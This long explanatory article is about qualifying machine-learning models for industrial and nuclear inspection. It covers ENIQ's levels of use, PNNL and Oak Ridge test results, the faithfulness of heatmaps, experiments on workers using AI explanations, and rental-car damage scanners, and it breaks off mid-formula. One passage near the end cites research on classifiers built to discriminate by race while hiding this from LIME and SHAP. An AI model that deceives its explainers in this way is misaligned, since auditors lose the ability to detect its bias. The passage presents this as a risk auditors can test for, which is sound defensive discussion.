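The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) writes guidance for the nuclear industry. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), known as Recommended Practice 13, distinguishes four ways to use a model:

| Use | What the analyst reads | Who answers for a missed crack |
|---|---|---|
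| 1. Second check | All the data, independently of the model | The analyst |
| 2. Assisted review | All the data, with the model's alerts | The analyst, under the model's influence |
| 3. Flag-only review | Only the areas the model flags | The model for unflagged areas, the analyst for the rest |
| 4. Full automation | Nothing | The model |

Ringhals moved from assisted review to flag-only review between two outages. The model stayed the same, but its errors mattered much more, because analysts no longer reviewed most of the data and could not find cracks the model had missed there. ASNT writes that human experts "still have the final say", which is true of the areas they look at, but if the model flags 3% of the data, its result is final for the other 97%.

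A made-up example shows what the safeguard is worth. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 90% of cracks. The model flags 95% of them, and the analyst correctly recognises 98% of the cracks it flags. If their errors are independent, the miss rates are:

- analyst alone: 10%
- assisted review: 5% × 10% + 95% × 2% = 2.4%
- flag-only review: 5% + 95% × 2% = 6.9%

Flag-only review beats the unaided analyst here but misses almost three times as many cracks as assisted review. Assisted review's real advantage is probably smaller, because a crack that is hard for the model may be hard for a person too. If the analyst missed every crack that the model missed, reading the unflagged data would find no more cracks.

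Flag-only review is already used outside the nuclear industry. Virkkunen describes an ultrasonic inspection of tubular axles, in use since 2019, in which the inspector looks only at the places the software has marked.

Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023) divide the uses differently, into five, in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. One is "analyst assistance", in which the model identifies regions for a person to review. They place it at a low level of autonomy and expect a higher standard of evidence for automated analysis. But this category could include both assisted and flag-only review, because it doesn't depend on whether the analyst also reads the remaining data. ENIQ's division is more useful to an auditor because it separates the two.

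ENIQ and EPRI disagree about whether software used as a second check needs qualification. EPRI tells operators that, after training, they can use it as a backup without qualification. ENIQ considers the argument that qualification is unnecessary because a person still does the full analysis, but concludes that every use requires it because the model's results may influence the analyst. EPRI's position is reasonable if the analyst signs off the result before seeing the model's, but an operator would need time-stamped records to prove that order.

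Even when a model "answers" for an area, the software can't bear the blame. Under ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the plant operator has ultimate responsibility for the inspection procedure and for the technical justification, the written case that the inspection works. The inspection company carries out the work, and the qualification body judges the evidence and issues certificates. Where the law requires qualification, a certificate is not approval, because the regulator makes that decision. If analysts no longer read the data that the model leaves unflagged, the qualification evidence must provide the assurance that their reading once provided.

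The operator has one advantage over a vial factory, since the lid stays in place and inspectors return to it. If they find a crack in a later outage, engineers can run the frozen model on the earlier recording to see whether it missed an early sign. This works only with a full decision record, and manual ultrasonic inspection produces no encoded record, according to EPRI Journal.

Returning to full human review may also become harder. ASNT's *AI Will Shape the Future of NDE Data Analysis* predicts inspections designed for AI from the start, with more channels of data because software can evaluate them in seconds. An analyst who distrusted such a system could not simply read all the data the way the analysts at Ringhals did in the first outage.

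### American tests of a related model

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has tested Trueflaw's software for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These tests are more informative than the Ringhals account because their results include the software's errors. They used a different model, for pipework welds that join two different metals, so the results don't apply directly to reactor lids.

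Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, ran recordings of PNNL's own mock-ups through the software. Most of the flaws were cracks made by repeated heating and cooling, and a few were notches cut with an electrical discharge. The team had made the recordings with the same procedure used to collect the software's training data, which should have favoured the model. A senior inspector then compared each indication (a place the software marked) with the known flaws.

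The model detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which fits 37 out of 40. The team's 95% range for the detection rate runs from 81% to 99%. Precision was 0.44, so fewer than half of the graded indications were real flaws. The number of false calls, *F*, follows from

37 / (37 + *F*) ≈ 0.44

which gives 47 or 48. The analyst's real workload was heavier still, because the software often marked one flaw several times and the team left the repeats out of the count. In one example, only two of six indications counted as detections, while three repeated a flaw already found and one had no size. Precision would also be much lower in a plant, where there are few flaws to find.

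The slides also give a "false call probability" of 44%, but if 44% of the graded indications were real, 56% were false. The number also cannot be the usual false-call rate, because the team did not count sound regions. Somebody may have entered the precision under the wrong label, or the figure may come from a separate calculation that is not in the slides. The count of about 48 false calls is safer to use.

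A newer model from the summer of 2025 found all the flaws but raised more false calls. Elen reports the same trade-off in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* and lists the high false-call rate as a limitation. The new model may be better at recognising cracks, or it may simply flag more readily. To find out which, the team would have to compare how many flaws the two models detect at the same number of false calls.

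Detecting all 40 flaws is also consistent with a true miss rate of about 7%, close to the 7.5% measured for the older model. The new model was tested on the same recordings, so an auditor would want to know whether the developers had learned which three flaws the old one missed.

### A model that found nothing and scored 73%

The same slides include experiments from Oak Ridge with a small research network, unrelated to Trueflaw's product. The researchers trained it on a steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on a section of pipe with three real cracks. The test set contained 128 images of flawed metal and 352 of sound metal. The network classified every image as sound, missing all the flaws but still scoring 73% accuracy (352 out of 480).

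PNNL's figures show the opposite pattern. Elen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.42 for the first Trueflaw model, although it found 92.5% of the flaws. They had no count of correctly passed regions, so they apparently divided the detections by the sum of detections, misses and false calls. The two accuracies measure different things, and ranking the models by them would put the one that found no flaws first.

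Accuracy can mislead even when the calculation stays the same. Sun and colleagues ran several versions of the Oak Ridge experiment on the same three cracks:

| Training and preparation | Flawed images found | Sound images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plate, test images cropped | 31% | 8% | 76% |
| One plate, test images not cropped | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Two plates, test images cropped | 95% | 50% | 62% |

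The version that found the most flaws had the lowest accuracy. The researchers cropped the training images to remove surface noise and unwanted reflections. When they did not crop the test images, the same trained network detected none of the cracks.

The 128 images are slices through only three cracks, so they are much weaker evidence than 128 separate flaws would be. The network can also be useful despite a low score per image, since an analyst might notice a crack after it flags just a few of the slices. In the run that found 31%, the network flagged some slices of all three cracks.

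The network did worst on the largest crack, though, which extends about two-thirds of the way through the wall. It flagged only 16% of that crack's slices, compared with 54% for the smallest crack. Sun and colleagues suggest two causes: the cracks were relatively small, and the sound had to pass through the weld to reach them. The result for the largest crack makes the weld the more likely explanation.

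Testing a network on the same specimen it was trained on can hide such failures. When the researchers trained a network on three cracks in another pipe section, it found 92% of the images of saw cuts in that section. On the other three specimens, it found 2%, 20% and none. Sun and colleagues therefore advise against using data from one specimen for both training and testing.

### When false calls give a warning

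Operators of a working plant can't measure missed cracks directly, because they don't know where the cracks are. They can count false calls, and ENIQ recommends watching that number closely. There is much more sound metal than flawed metal, so a model given unfamiliar data has far more opportunities to make a false call than to miss a crack.

Suppose a lid's recordings consist of 100,000 segments, one of which contains a crack, and the model normally flags 3,000. If a worn probe makes the recordings noisier and the model flags 4,000, inspectors can see the change the same day. If the same fault cut the model's sensitivity from 95% to 60%, the drop could change only the result for the cracked segment, and nobody would know that the result was wrong.

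ENIQ expects trouble to appear first as a rise in false calls. The Oak Ridge data show that it can also appear as a fall. Sun and colleagues trained networks on one plate with the sound entering at one angle, and tested them on the same plate at another:

| Trained at | Tested at | Flawed images found | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 60° | 0% | 0% |
| 45° | 70° | 0% | 0% |
| 60° | 70° | 2% | 0% |
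| 70° | 45° | 80% | 4% |
| 60° | 45° | 99% | 84% |
| 70° | 60° | 100% | 97% |

In the three tests where the network missed nearly every flaw, it raised no false calls. The networks that raised many false calls still found almost every flaw. Switching to another type of probe also produced no detections and no false calls on three of the four plates and pipes. An alarm triggered only by a rise in false calls would have missed all of these detection failures.

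These networks were small and trained on very little data, so a commercial model may fail differently. In any case, an operator can easily set a lower limit as well as an upper one on the share of data the model flags. If a model that normally flags 3% of the data suddenly flags 0.1%, someone should check the probe, the settings and the preprocessing before accepting that the lid is unusually clean.

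Engineers could insert virtual flaws into the plant's own recordings and count how many the model flags, instead of checking unflagged data at random. Factories run a similar test when they send seeded vials down the line. PNNL plans to evaluate virtually modified data. The virtual flaws would need to come from a different source than those used in training, or the model might recognise the way the software makes them.

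### Can test results replace physical reasoning?

Conventional qualification rarely relies on test results alone, because nobody can make enough cracked test pieces for good statistics. Engineers also use physics to extend the results from a few difficult flaws to a whole range. For example, a crack tilted away from the probe sends back less sound. If the smallest relevant crack at the worst tilt still produces a clear signal, larger cracks at better angles should too.

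A learned model weakens that argument. A large crack may return a strong signal, but the model can still miss it because nothing similar appeared in training. ENIQ says that flaw types with few training examples may count as worst cases for a model, even if the physics makes them easy to detect. It expects the case for a model to rest more on experiments than on physical reasoning, which increases the need for test flaws that were already scarce.

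Engineers still have good reason to judge a model by its results. Human analysts also use experience that no procedure fully describes, and their performance changes when they are tired and when they move from a trial to real work. A frozen model isn't affected by fatigue, and its developers can test it on many more recordings than a person could read. ENIQ therefore treats a frozen model much like any other version-controlled software and doesn't expect engineers to justify every parameter.

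The tests may have the same gaps as the training data. In the ASNT article *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Lindgren wants statistical bounds on performance before engineers base decisions on a method. But he warns that statistical methods tend to ignore rare features, which may be signs of a flaw, unless the training data contain enough of them. Simulated flaws help only if they reproduce the variety of real ones. The US Air Force's research laboratory therefore combines learned models with rules and physical models and keeps inspectors involved, ASNT reports.

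The Oak Ridge results support Lindgren's concern. A good test score was a poor guide to performance once the angle, probe or specimen changed, and the score alone could not be used to tell how well the model would work under other conditions. Test results can reasonably replace an explanation of how the model reaches its decisions, provided the equipment and data preparation stay within the tested range. Engineers still need physical reasoning to show that the test flaws, real or virtual, resemble the cracks that could form in the plant.

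ENIQ's general methodology, published in April 2026, does little to settle the matter. It adds Recommended Practice 13 to its references and list of guidance, but most of the other changes reorganise the text or expand on general matters such as the qualification body. ENIQ still prefers open trials for procedures and equipment, because the inspection team can then explain its results in detail. The 2021 guidance recommends a single blind trial for a learned model, partly to keep the test independent of the model's development. Ringhals held both open and blind trials.

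Under the methodology, a procedure is also unsuitable for qualification if it doesn't describe the decision steps in full. Taken literally, this could exclude a neural network. The stated reason is that results might depend too much on one expert's experience, which is less of a problem with a frozen model that anyone can rerun. The next edition should clarify whether ENIQ intends the rule to exclude such models.

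Certificates for people usually expire, while those for procedures and equipment can remain valid indefinitely unless something changes. A frozen model would presumably be treated like procedures and equipment, even though the plant around it ages. Technical changes must go back to the qualification body, and the operator must be able to trace each revision to the certified one. Draft European medicine rules similarly require change control. The operator must also update the file when evidence from the plant contradicts the qualification. If inspectors review only what the model flags, such evidence might take years to appear.

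Retraining also counts as a technical change. ENIQ outlines an approach in which the approved model stays unchanged while a second model trains on new inspection data in parallel. Nobody may use the second model's results until it has qualified as the next version.

### The position in the United States

In the United States, the NRC and the industry set up a testing programme after inspections missed flaws that later led to leaks, according to EPRI Journal. The resulting qualification rules, now Appendix VIII of a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), require a demonstration that inspectors, procedures and equipment can find and size flaws. OECD NEA (2022) dates the current federal inspection and qualification requirements for reactor lids to August 2017 and describes a 2018 proposal to add a dedicated supplement to the appendix.

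EPRI said in February 2025 that inspection companies could now develop AI-assisted procedures and seek to qualify them under the ASME code, though it was still working on a protocol for doing so. The month before, NRC (2025) had put an ASME update "including AI/ML Actions" on the agenda of its annual meeting with the industry. A year later, NRC (2026) scheduled an industry talk on the qualification protocol and a talk by its own staff on using AI in these inspections. The title of the industry's paper, listed in NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026), still described the protocol as a "development".

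In February 2026, the NRC proposed to adopt the 2023 edition of the ASME code, with conditions, and to let operators use newly listed code cases as alternatives to the standard rules (NRC 2026). The 2023 edition predates the Ringhals qualification by two years. According to EPRI Journal, regulators support current uses, in which analysts stay involved, but analysis without human review would require regulatory changes and much more evidence.

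## Do heatmaps show what the classifier used? Experiments in industrial inspection

Engineers qualified the Ringhals model without an account of what it responded to, whereas draft Annex 22 would require a record of the features behind each test classification. This record is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies the features that drove the score. In tests of faithfulness on industrial images, some heatmaps passed easily and others did no better than chance, sometimes for the same classifier.

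### Dividing a score among parts of an image

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a vial a score of 0.83, and the photograph contains two unusual regions: a dark speck in the liquid and a reflection at the base. An engineer can cover one or both and run the classifier again. The scores here are made up:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Speck only | 0.45 |
| Reflection only | 0.15 |
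| Both | 0.83 |

How much credit the speck deserves depends on the order in which the engineer uncovers the regions. If the speck comes first, it adds 0.40 and the reflection then adds 0.38. If the reflection comes first, it adds only 0.10 and the speck adds 0.68. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for players who win a prize together and have to divide it. His solution averages each player's contribution over all possible orders:

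*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of regions, *v*(*S*) is the score when only the regions in the set *S* are visible, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out region *i*. With two regions, each order has a weight of one half:

- speck: ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.68 = 0.54
- reflection: ½ × 0.38 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.24

The two shares add up to 0.78, the difference between 0.83 and 0.05. SHAP is a family of methods that apply this formula to classifiers. An image with 60 regions has more than a billion billion combinations, so SHAP normally estimates the shares from a sample of them.

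Covering a region means replacing its pixels with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the scores. Suppose the engineer uses black patches, and the classifier responds to a black patch much as it does to a speck. The four scores might then be 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.83, and the speck's share would fall from 0.54 to 0.14, even though the photograph and the classifier are the same.

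LIME also hides parts of the image at random, but then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The formula adds a fixed amount for each visible region. If LIME gave equal weight to the four versions in the first table, it would also arrive at 0.54 and 0.24. But the formula would predict 0.76 for the full photograph instead of 0.83, because it can't represent the extra effect of the two regions together. A LIME explanation describes this simpler formula, which may not be close to the classifier.

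Gradient-based methods avoid most of the re-running of the classifier. They calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This can mislead when a speck is already dark enough to push the score close to 1, because making it slightly darker barely changes the score, even though the speck is the only reason the score is high.

Grad-CAM applies gradients inside the network. A convolutional network, the older standard design for image classification, turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a different learned pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score depends on each grid, adds the grids together using those weights, keeps only the positive values and stretches the result over the picture. The stretching can hide how little detail the map contains. In one of the classifiers that Jia and colleagues tested, the final grid is two by two,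 so the smooth map comes from four numbers.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should make the score fall quickly. In a deletion test, software removes pixels in the heatmap's order, records the score after each step and measures the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area indicates a more faithful map. In the vial example, the score starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.15 and then 0.05 if the map ranks the speck first, or to 0.45 and then 0.05 if it ranks the reflection first. If the regions are equally large, the areas are about 0.30 and 0.45, so the first map is more faithful. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area indicates a more faithful map.

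The test can give misleading results. A vial with a grey square in the middle looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the square rather than because the speck is gone. On a photograph of leather, a blanked-out patch may resemble a hole, so a defect classifier might keep reporting a defect whatever the software removes. If a vial has two cracks and either is enough for a high score, deleting one barely changes the score, even though a map that highlights it is correct.

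Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem of unnatural images by retraining the network on the altered images after each round of deletions. Several popular methods were no better at identifying important pixels than random selection. But the retrained network is a different model from the one on the production line, which is the one an auditor wants to know about.

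Unlike researchers with a fixed set of pictures, a factory can change the lamp so that the reflection disappears, photograph the same vial again and see whether the score falls. The new picture is realistic, and the result is direct evidence of whether the reflection mattered. Retaking the picture is more work than painting over pixels, so it suits a disputed decision better than a routine test.

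An older check changes the classifier instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps. Randomizing the parameters erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what it learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Grad-CAM passed, which was useful to know but showed only that its maps depended on the parameters in some way.

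### The wafer-map audit

Jia and colleagues ran the harder test of Grad-CAM on WM-811K, a public collection of 811,457 wafer maps, 172,950 of them labelled. Each map is a grid showing which chips on a silicon wafer work and which have failed. The classifier sorts each map into one of nine classes, such as a ring of failures at the edge, a cluster in the centre or no pattern.

Of the four classifiers, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, and ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers. ViT-Tiny cuts the map into 256 small patches and calculates "attention" weights that control how much information passes between them. Swin-Tiny limits attention to local windows and produces coarse grids like those of a convolutional network.

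The researchers matched each classifier with the heatmap method that seemed to suit its design. For ViT-Tiny they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all twelve layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the final result. They used Grad-CAM for the other three. They also tried RISE on all four. RISE hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and assigns the most importance to the parts that were visible when the score was high, without using the network's internals.

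The deletion test replaced pixels with zero, the value for the empty background around a wafer. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better, for 198 maps and one training run of each classifier. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Classifier | Heatmap method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion, heatmap's order | Deletion, random order | Deletion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
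| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 |
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 79.9% | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 |

For the two most accurate classifiers, Grad-CAM was about as informative as a random list of pixels. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the pixels lowered ResNet18's score by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.49 for ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout. This may be because ResNet18's maps had a nearly identical blob in the upper left of every example wafer, whatever the defect. The blob looked like a plausible explanation when laid over the wafer because the wafer's pattern showed through.

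This also shows a problem with judging a method by how stable its maps are. When Jia and colleagues rotated, shifted or slightly blemished the wafers, DenseNet121's maps changed less on average than ViT-Tiny's. But a method that always highlighted the same corner would also score very well on that measure, regardless of what the classifier used.

The difference came mostly from the pairing of method and classifier. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, the deletion result worsened from 0.221 to 0.492, no better than random order. With RISE, all four classifiers scored between 0.091 and 0.130. The ranking was the same on the 140 wafers that all four classifiers got right, so ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy doesn't explain its better maps.

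Jia and colleagues conclude that an explanation tends to be more faithful when it draws on the parts of the network that carry information to the decision. They advise choosing Grad-CAM for networks with spatial grids and Attention Rollout for transformers like ViT-Tiny. This advice is a reasonable guide to compatibility, but it would have led an engineer to the two Grad-CAM pairings that did no better than chance. The comparison with random order is the more valuable part of the audit and takes little work.

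RISE's excellent results should be read with some caution. RISE finds important pixels by setting parts of the image to zero, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero, so we should expect RISE to do well on it.

The ranking also depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. When the researchers blurred them instead of setting them to zero, ViT-Tiny's result rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet18 became the best of the four at 0.559. One likely reason is that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves part of the cluster visible. The blurred test had no random baseline, so it isn't clear whether any of the four beat chance on it. Zero is a natural choice for wafer maps, where it means "no chip here", but an auditor who saw only one of the two rankings would have drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

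The results changed again on the photographs in MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 pictures of objects and materials, such as metal nuts and leather, with the defects outlined by hand. Grad-CAM beat RISE for all three classifiers with spatial grids. ViT-Tiny's Attention Rollout had the worst deletion result of the classifiers' own methods, at 0.770, yet its maps overlapped the real defects more than any others did. A heatmap that closely matches a defect may therefore be a poor guide to which pixels produced the score. This part of the study used one training run per classifier and networks already trained on everyday photographs, so it is better evidence that results don't transfer than it is for any new ranking.

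### Factory workers with and without heatmaps

Whether a heatmap helps workers find defects is a separate question from whether it faithfully shows what the classifier used. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested the first question at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect.

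Of the 56 people who took part, the researchers left out six who ran out of time and two who had approved everything. The results for the other 48, and for the AI without a person, were as follows:

| | Score only (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
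| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

The heatmaps improved every measure without slowing the workers down. But the last row is based on only five AI mistakes in the 200 pictures, three false calls and two missed defects, according to the supplement to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues. Its percentages match 95 of 110 decisions without heatmaps and 126 of 130 with them, all about the same five boards.

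The percentages work out to about 13 mistakes per 200 boards for a worker with only the score and about 3 for a worker with a heatmap. Nearly all of that difference, about 10 mistakes, arose because workers with heatmaps overruled the AI less often when it was right. Catching more of the AI's errors accounted for only about half a mistake per worker. Workers without heatmaps did considerably worse than the AI would have done alone.

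That is still very valuable to a factory, but it is weaker support for the idea that a person with a heatmap will catch the machine's errors, which a safety case usually needs. People recruited online without factory experience also gained 6.3 percentage points of balanced accuracy, compared with 7.7 for the workers. Because inexperienced people benefited almost as much, the maps probably work mostly by showing people where to look, and less by letting experts check the machine's reasoning against their own knowledge.

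The same team ran a second experiment with 113 American radiologists and 50 chest X-rays, using Grad-CAM heatmaps. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8% with the heatmaps. Radiologists who saw them accepted more of the correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). The AI again made only five mistakes, so the difference in overruling may be chance. But the results would also fit if heatmaps make predictions more persuasive whether or not they are correct.

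### When the map points to the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated the AI so that they could decide exactly when it would be wrong. Participants looked at a mould of 81 chocolate bars and had up to five seconds to report whether one was faulty. They always knew the AI's verdict. In half of the experiment, they also saw a red box around the supposed fault.

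In a tenth of the trials, the AI correctly reported a fault but the box was around an intact bar. A participant who ignored the box and accepted the verdict would have been right. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. The second version used only the type of fault that people had found hardest to see:

| Second experiment | Errors without box | Errors with box |
|---|---|---|
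| Box on the real fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Box on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI missed the fault, so no box | 43.1% | 50.9% (difference not significant) |
| AI reported a fault that wasn't there | 9.5% | 6.7% (difference not significant) |

The misplaced boxes led participants to reject a correct verdict. Eye tracking suggests that they checked the box, found an intact bar and often stopped looking. With a misplaced box, they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%.

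Averaged over all the trials, the boxes still roughly halved the errors, from 24.3% to 12.5%. On these figures, they would reduce missed faults unless more than about 55% of the boxes on faulty moulds were misplaced. The benefit looks robust on average, but inspectors could still miss one type of defect again and again if the misplaced boxes were concentrated there. This would happen if the classifier responded to a reflection that happens to accompany that type of defect.

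Several things limit how far the result generalizes. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, the time limit was tight, and a sharp red box may hold attention more than a diffuse heatmap does. Two-thirds of the moulds had a fault, far more than in a working chocolate factory. The Siemens workers had more time to look elsewhere, since they had about ten seconds per picture and used only five.

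A larger medical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had a similar result. They gave clinicians X-rays and AI predictions for patients with respiratory failure, and made some of the AI models systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heatmaps, which could have exposed the bias, reduced the drop only to about 9 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

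*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of studies of clinicians working with AI, also reports mixed effects from explanations and from information about uncertainty. The outcome with AI was positive in 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI.

Two studies from 2026 address what people think of explanations rather than whether people catch errors. *When more precision is worse* (2026) describes earlier work in which people rated an AI more highly when the pictures used to explain its decision closely copied the scene, and lower when the pictures generalised over a less relevant feature. That preference could lead people to trust a classifier that has memorised irrelevant detail. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how heatmap captions written by a language model affect people's sense of understanding and trust. The caption for a circuit-board heatmap states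 that the map marks where the model found an anomaly, not why the anomaly occurred. The warning is sensible, but a person can feel better informed after reading it and still approve a defective board.

### Should the model be readable to begin with?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that people should use models they can understand. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, users can't tell which cases those are. She also disputes that understandable models must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age or a bearing's temperature.

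A short list of rules about pixels can't classify images, because no single pixel means anything on its own. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. The classifier calculates its result from these comparisons, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. A person can see which patches the network matched, but may not be able to see why, because a neural network computes the similarity.

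The Siemens experiment supports Rudin more than its title suggests. Its "black box" compared each board with pictures of faultless boards, using a standard formula for image similarity rather than a neural network, and the heatmap marked where the new board differed. The heatmap therefore came close to showing the calculation itself. The radiologists had a neural network with a separately computed Grad-CAM map, and the heatmaps did not help them overrule wrong predictions. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the type of heatmap caused the different results, but a factory that can solve its problem by comparing boards with a good example has little reason to start with a more opaque method.

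The opposing view is that accuracy and testing matter more than understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi et al., 2021) likewise recommends thorough validation over explanations of individual decisions.

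*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a prototype for inspecting steel. Its classifier named the type of defect correctly in 99.3% of test pictures, but accuracy fell to 87.8% on mildly degraded pictures and below 40% on more strongly degraded ones. An engineer could have studied Grad-CAM maps of the clean pictures without discovering this weakness.

However, tests can miss problems that a heatmap would reveal. Suppose a factory photographed all its defective training vials under a newer, brighter lamp. A classifier that responds only to brightness would do very well on test pictures from the same collection. A faithful heatmap that highlighted the background would reveal the problem before the classifier was used on a line with different lamps. London's aspirin trials were less prone to this problem because researchers assigned the treatment at random, whereas cracks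 in vials aren't randomly assigned.

When the inputs are a handful of meaningful measurements, Rudin's advice seems right, and whoever wants an opaque model should have to justify it. For photographs, the evidence favours choosing the classifier that performs best in realistic tests and using heatmaps to look for shortcuts it may have learned. The wafer audit suggests that getting useful heatmaps needn't mean accepting lower accuracy. ViT-Tiny made about twice as many errors as DenseNet121 on the balanced measure, which is a lot to accept just for its maps, and RISE produced a map for DenseNet121 that also passed the deletion test. RISE's 4,000 runs would take four minutes at the 0.06 seconds per picture that Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya measured for their classifier on an ordinary processor. That is far too slow for a production line but fast enough for examining a disputed item.

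### What a stored heatmap can prove

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's prototype saves each Grad-CAM map along with the original picture and the inspection record. They describe the maps as visual evidence for the operator and not as proof that the model is correct. An auditor who opens such a file needs further evidence for almost any conclusion:

| Conclusion | What the auditor needs besides the map |
|---|---|
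| The inspector saw this map | A time-stamped record of the display |
| The highlighted region raised the score | A deletion test on this picture, compared with random order and repeated with another fill |
| Nothing else mattered | The same test on the other regions |
| The classifier responded to the defect | The deletion test and the defect's true position |
| The decision was correct | The ground truth |
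| The classifier works on other items | Results from a representative test set |

The first row is the best reason to store the picture of the map. If the factory has kept the original photograph, the model and the settings of the heatmap method, an engineer can compute the map again at any time, but nobody can later recover what the inspector had on the screen. Müller and colleagues' results make that important, because a misplaced highlight can turn a correct rejection into a wrong approval, and without the stored picture the record would show only the inspector's error.

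The settings reported with a heatmap have to include the method, the layer of the network and whatever replaced the hidden pixels. Otherwise an operator defending a classifier could try several methods and report only the map that looks best. A classifier can also be built to deceive the explanation method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but did not do so on the artificial variations that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations omitted race. An auditor who suspects this should test the classifier on real variations, such as a second photograph taken under another lamp.

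Colours can also mislead, because software often rescales each map so that its highest value is the brightest red. The map of a vial that passed with a score of 0.12 can therefore look as alarming as that of a vial rejected at 0.83, although hardly anything in the first image raised the score. Storing the unscaled values with each map is an easy way to avoid this confusion. These values don't explain why the classifier missed a splinter, however, because a map of what raised the score shows little when the classifier barely responded to the splinter.

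## Rental car damage scanners: when the person charged disputes the result

Hertz started using damage scanners in Atlanta in late 2024. When Hertz bills a renter for damage found by a scanner, the renter also gets two photographs of the same part of the car, one from before the rental and one from after, which are much easier to read than a heatmap. Renters have disputed some of the results since the scanners were introduced, although anyone could check them by looking at the car.

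### From two scans to a bill

UVeye, an Israeli company, makes the scanners. The renter drives past bright lights and high-resolution cameras when leaving the lot and again when returning. Software compares the two sets of pictures and prepares a damage report, and the renter gets a bill through a web app. According to *AI is making sure you pay for that ding* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, Hertz reviews the report only if the renter objects after receiving the bill.

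To get from photographs to a bill, the system has to make separate decisions about whether there is a mark, whether it is new, whether it is big enough to charge for, and what the repair costs. UVeye's learned classifier presumably makes the first two. The third involves a written rule, since Hertz has confirmed that it uses a one-inch standard for dents. How the system calculates the price is not public.

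Because the system looks for changes, a mark that it misses at pick-up can become a false charge later. Hertz doesn't explain whether the software compares the pictures directly or lists the marks in each scan and subtracts one list from the other. Suppose it uses lists, and finds a particular old dent with probability *d* in each scan, independently. It will charge the renter for that dent if it misses it at pick-up and finds it on return, which happens with probability

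(1 − *d*) × *d*

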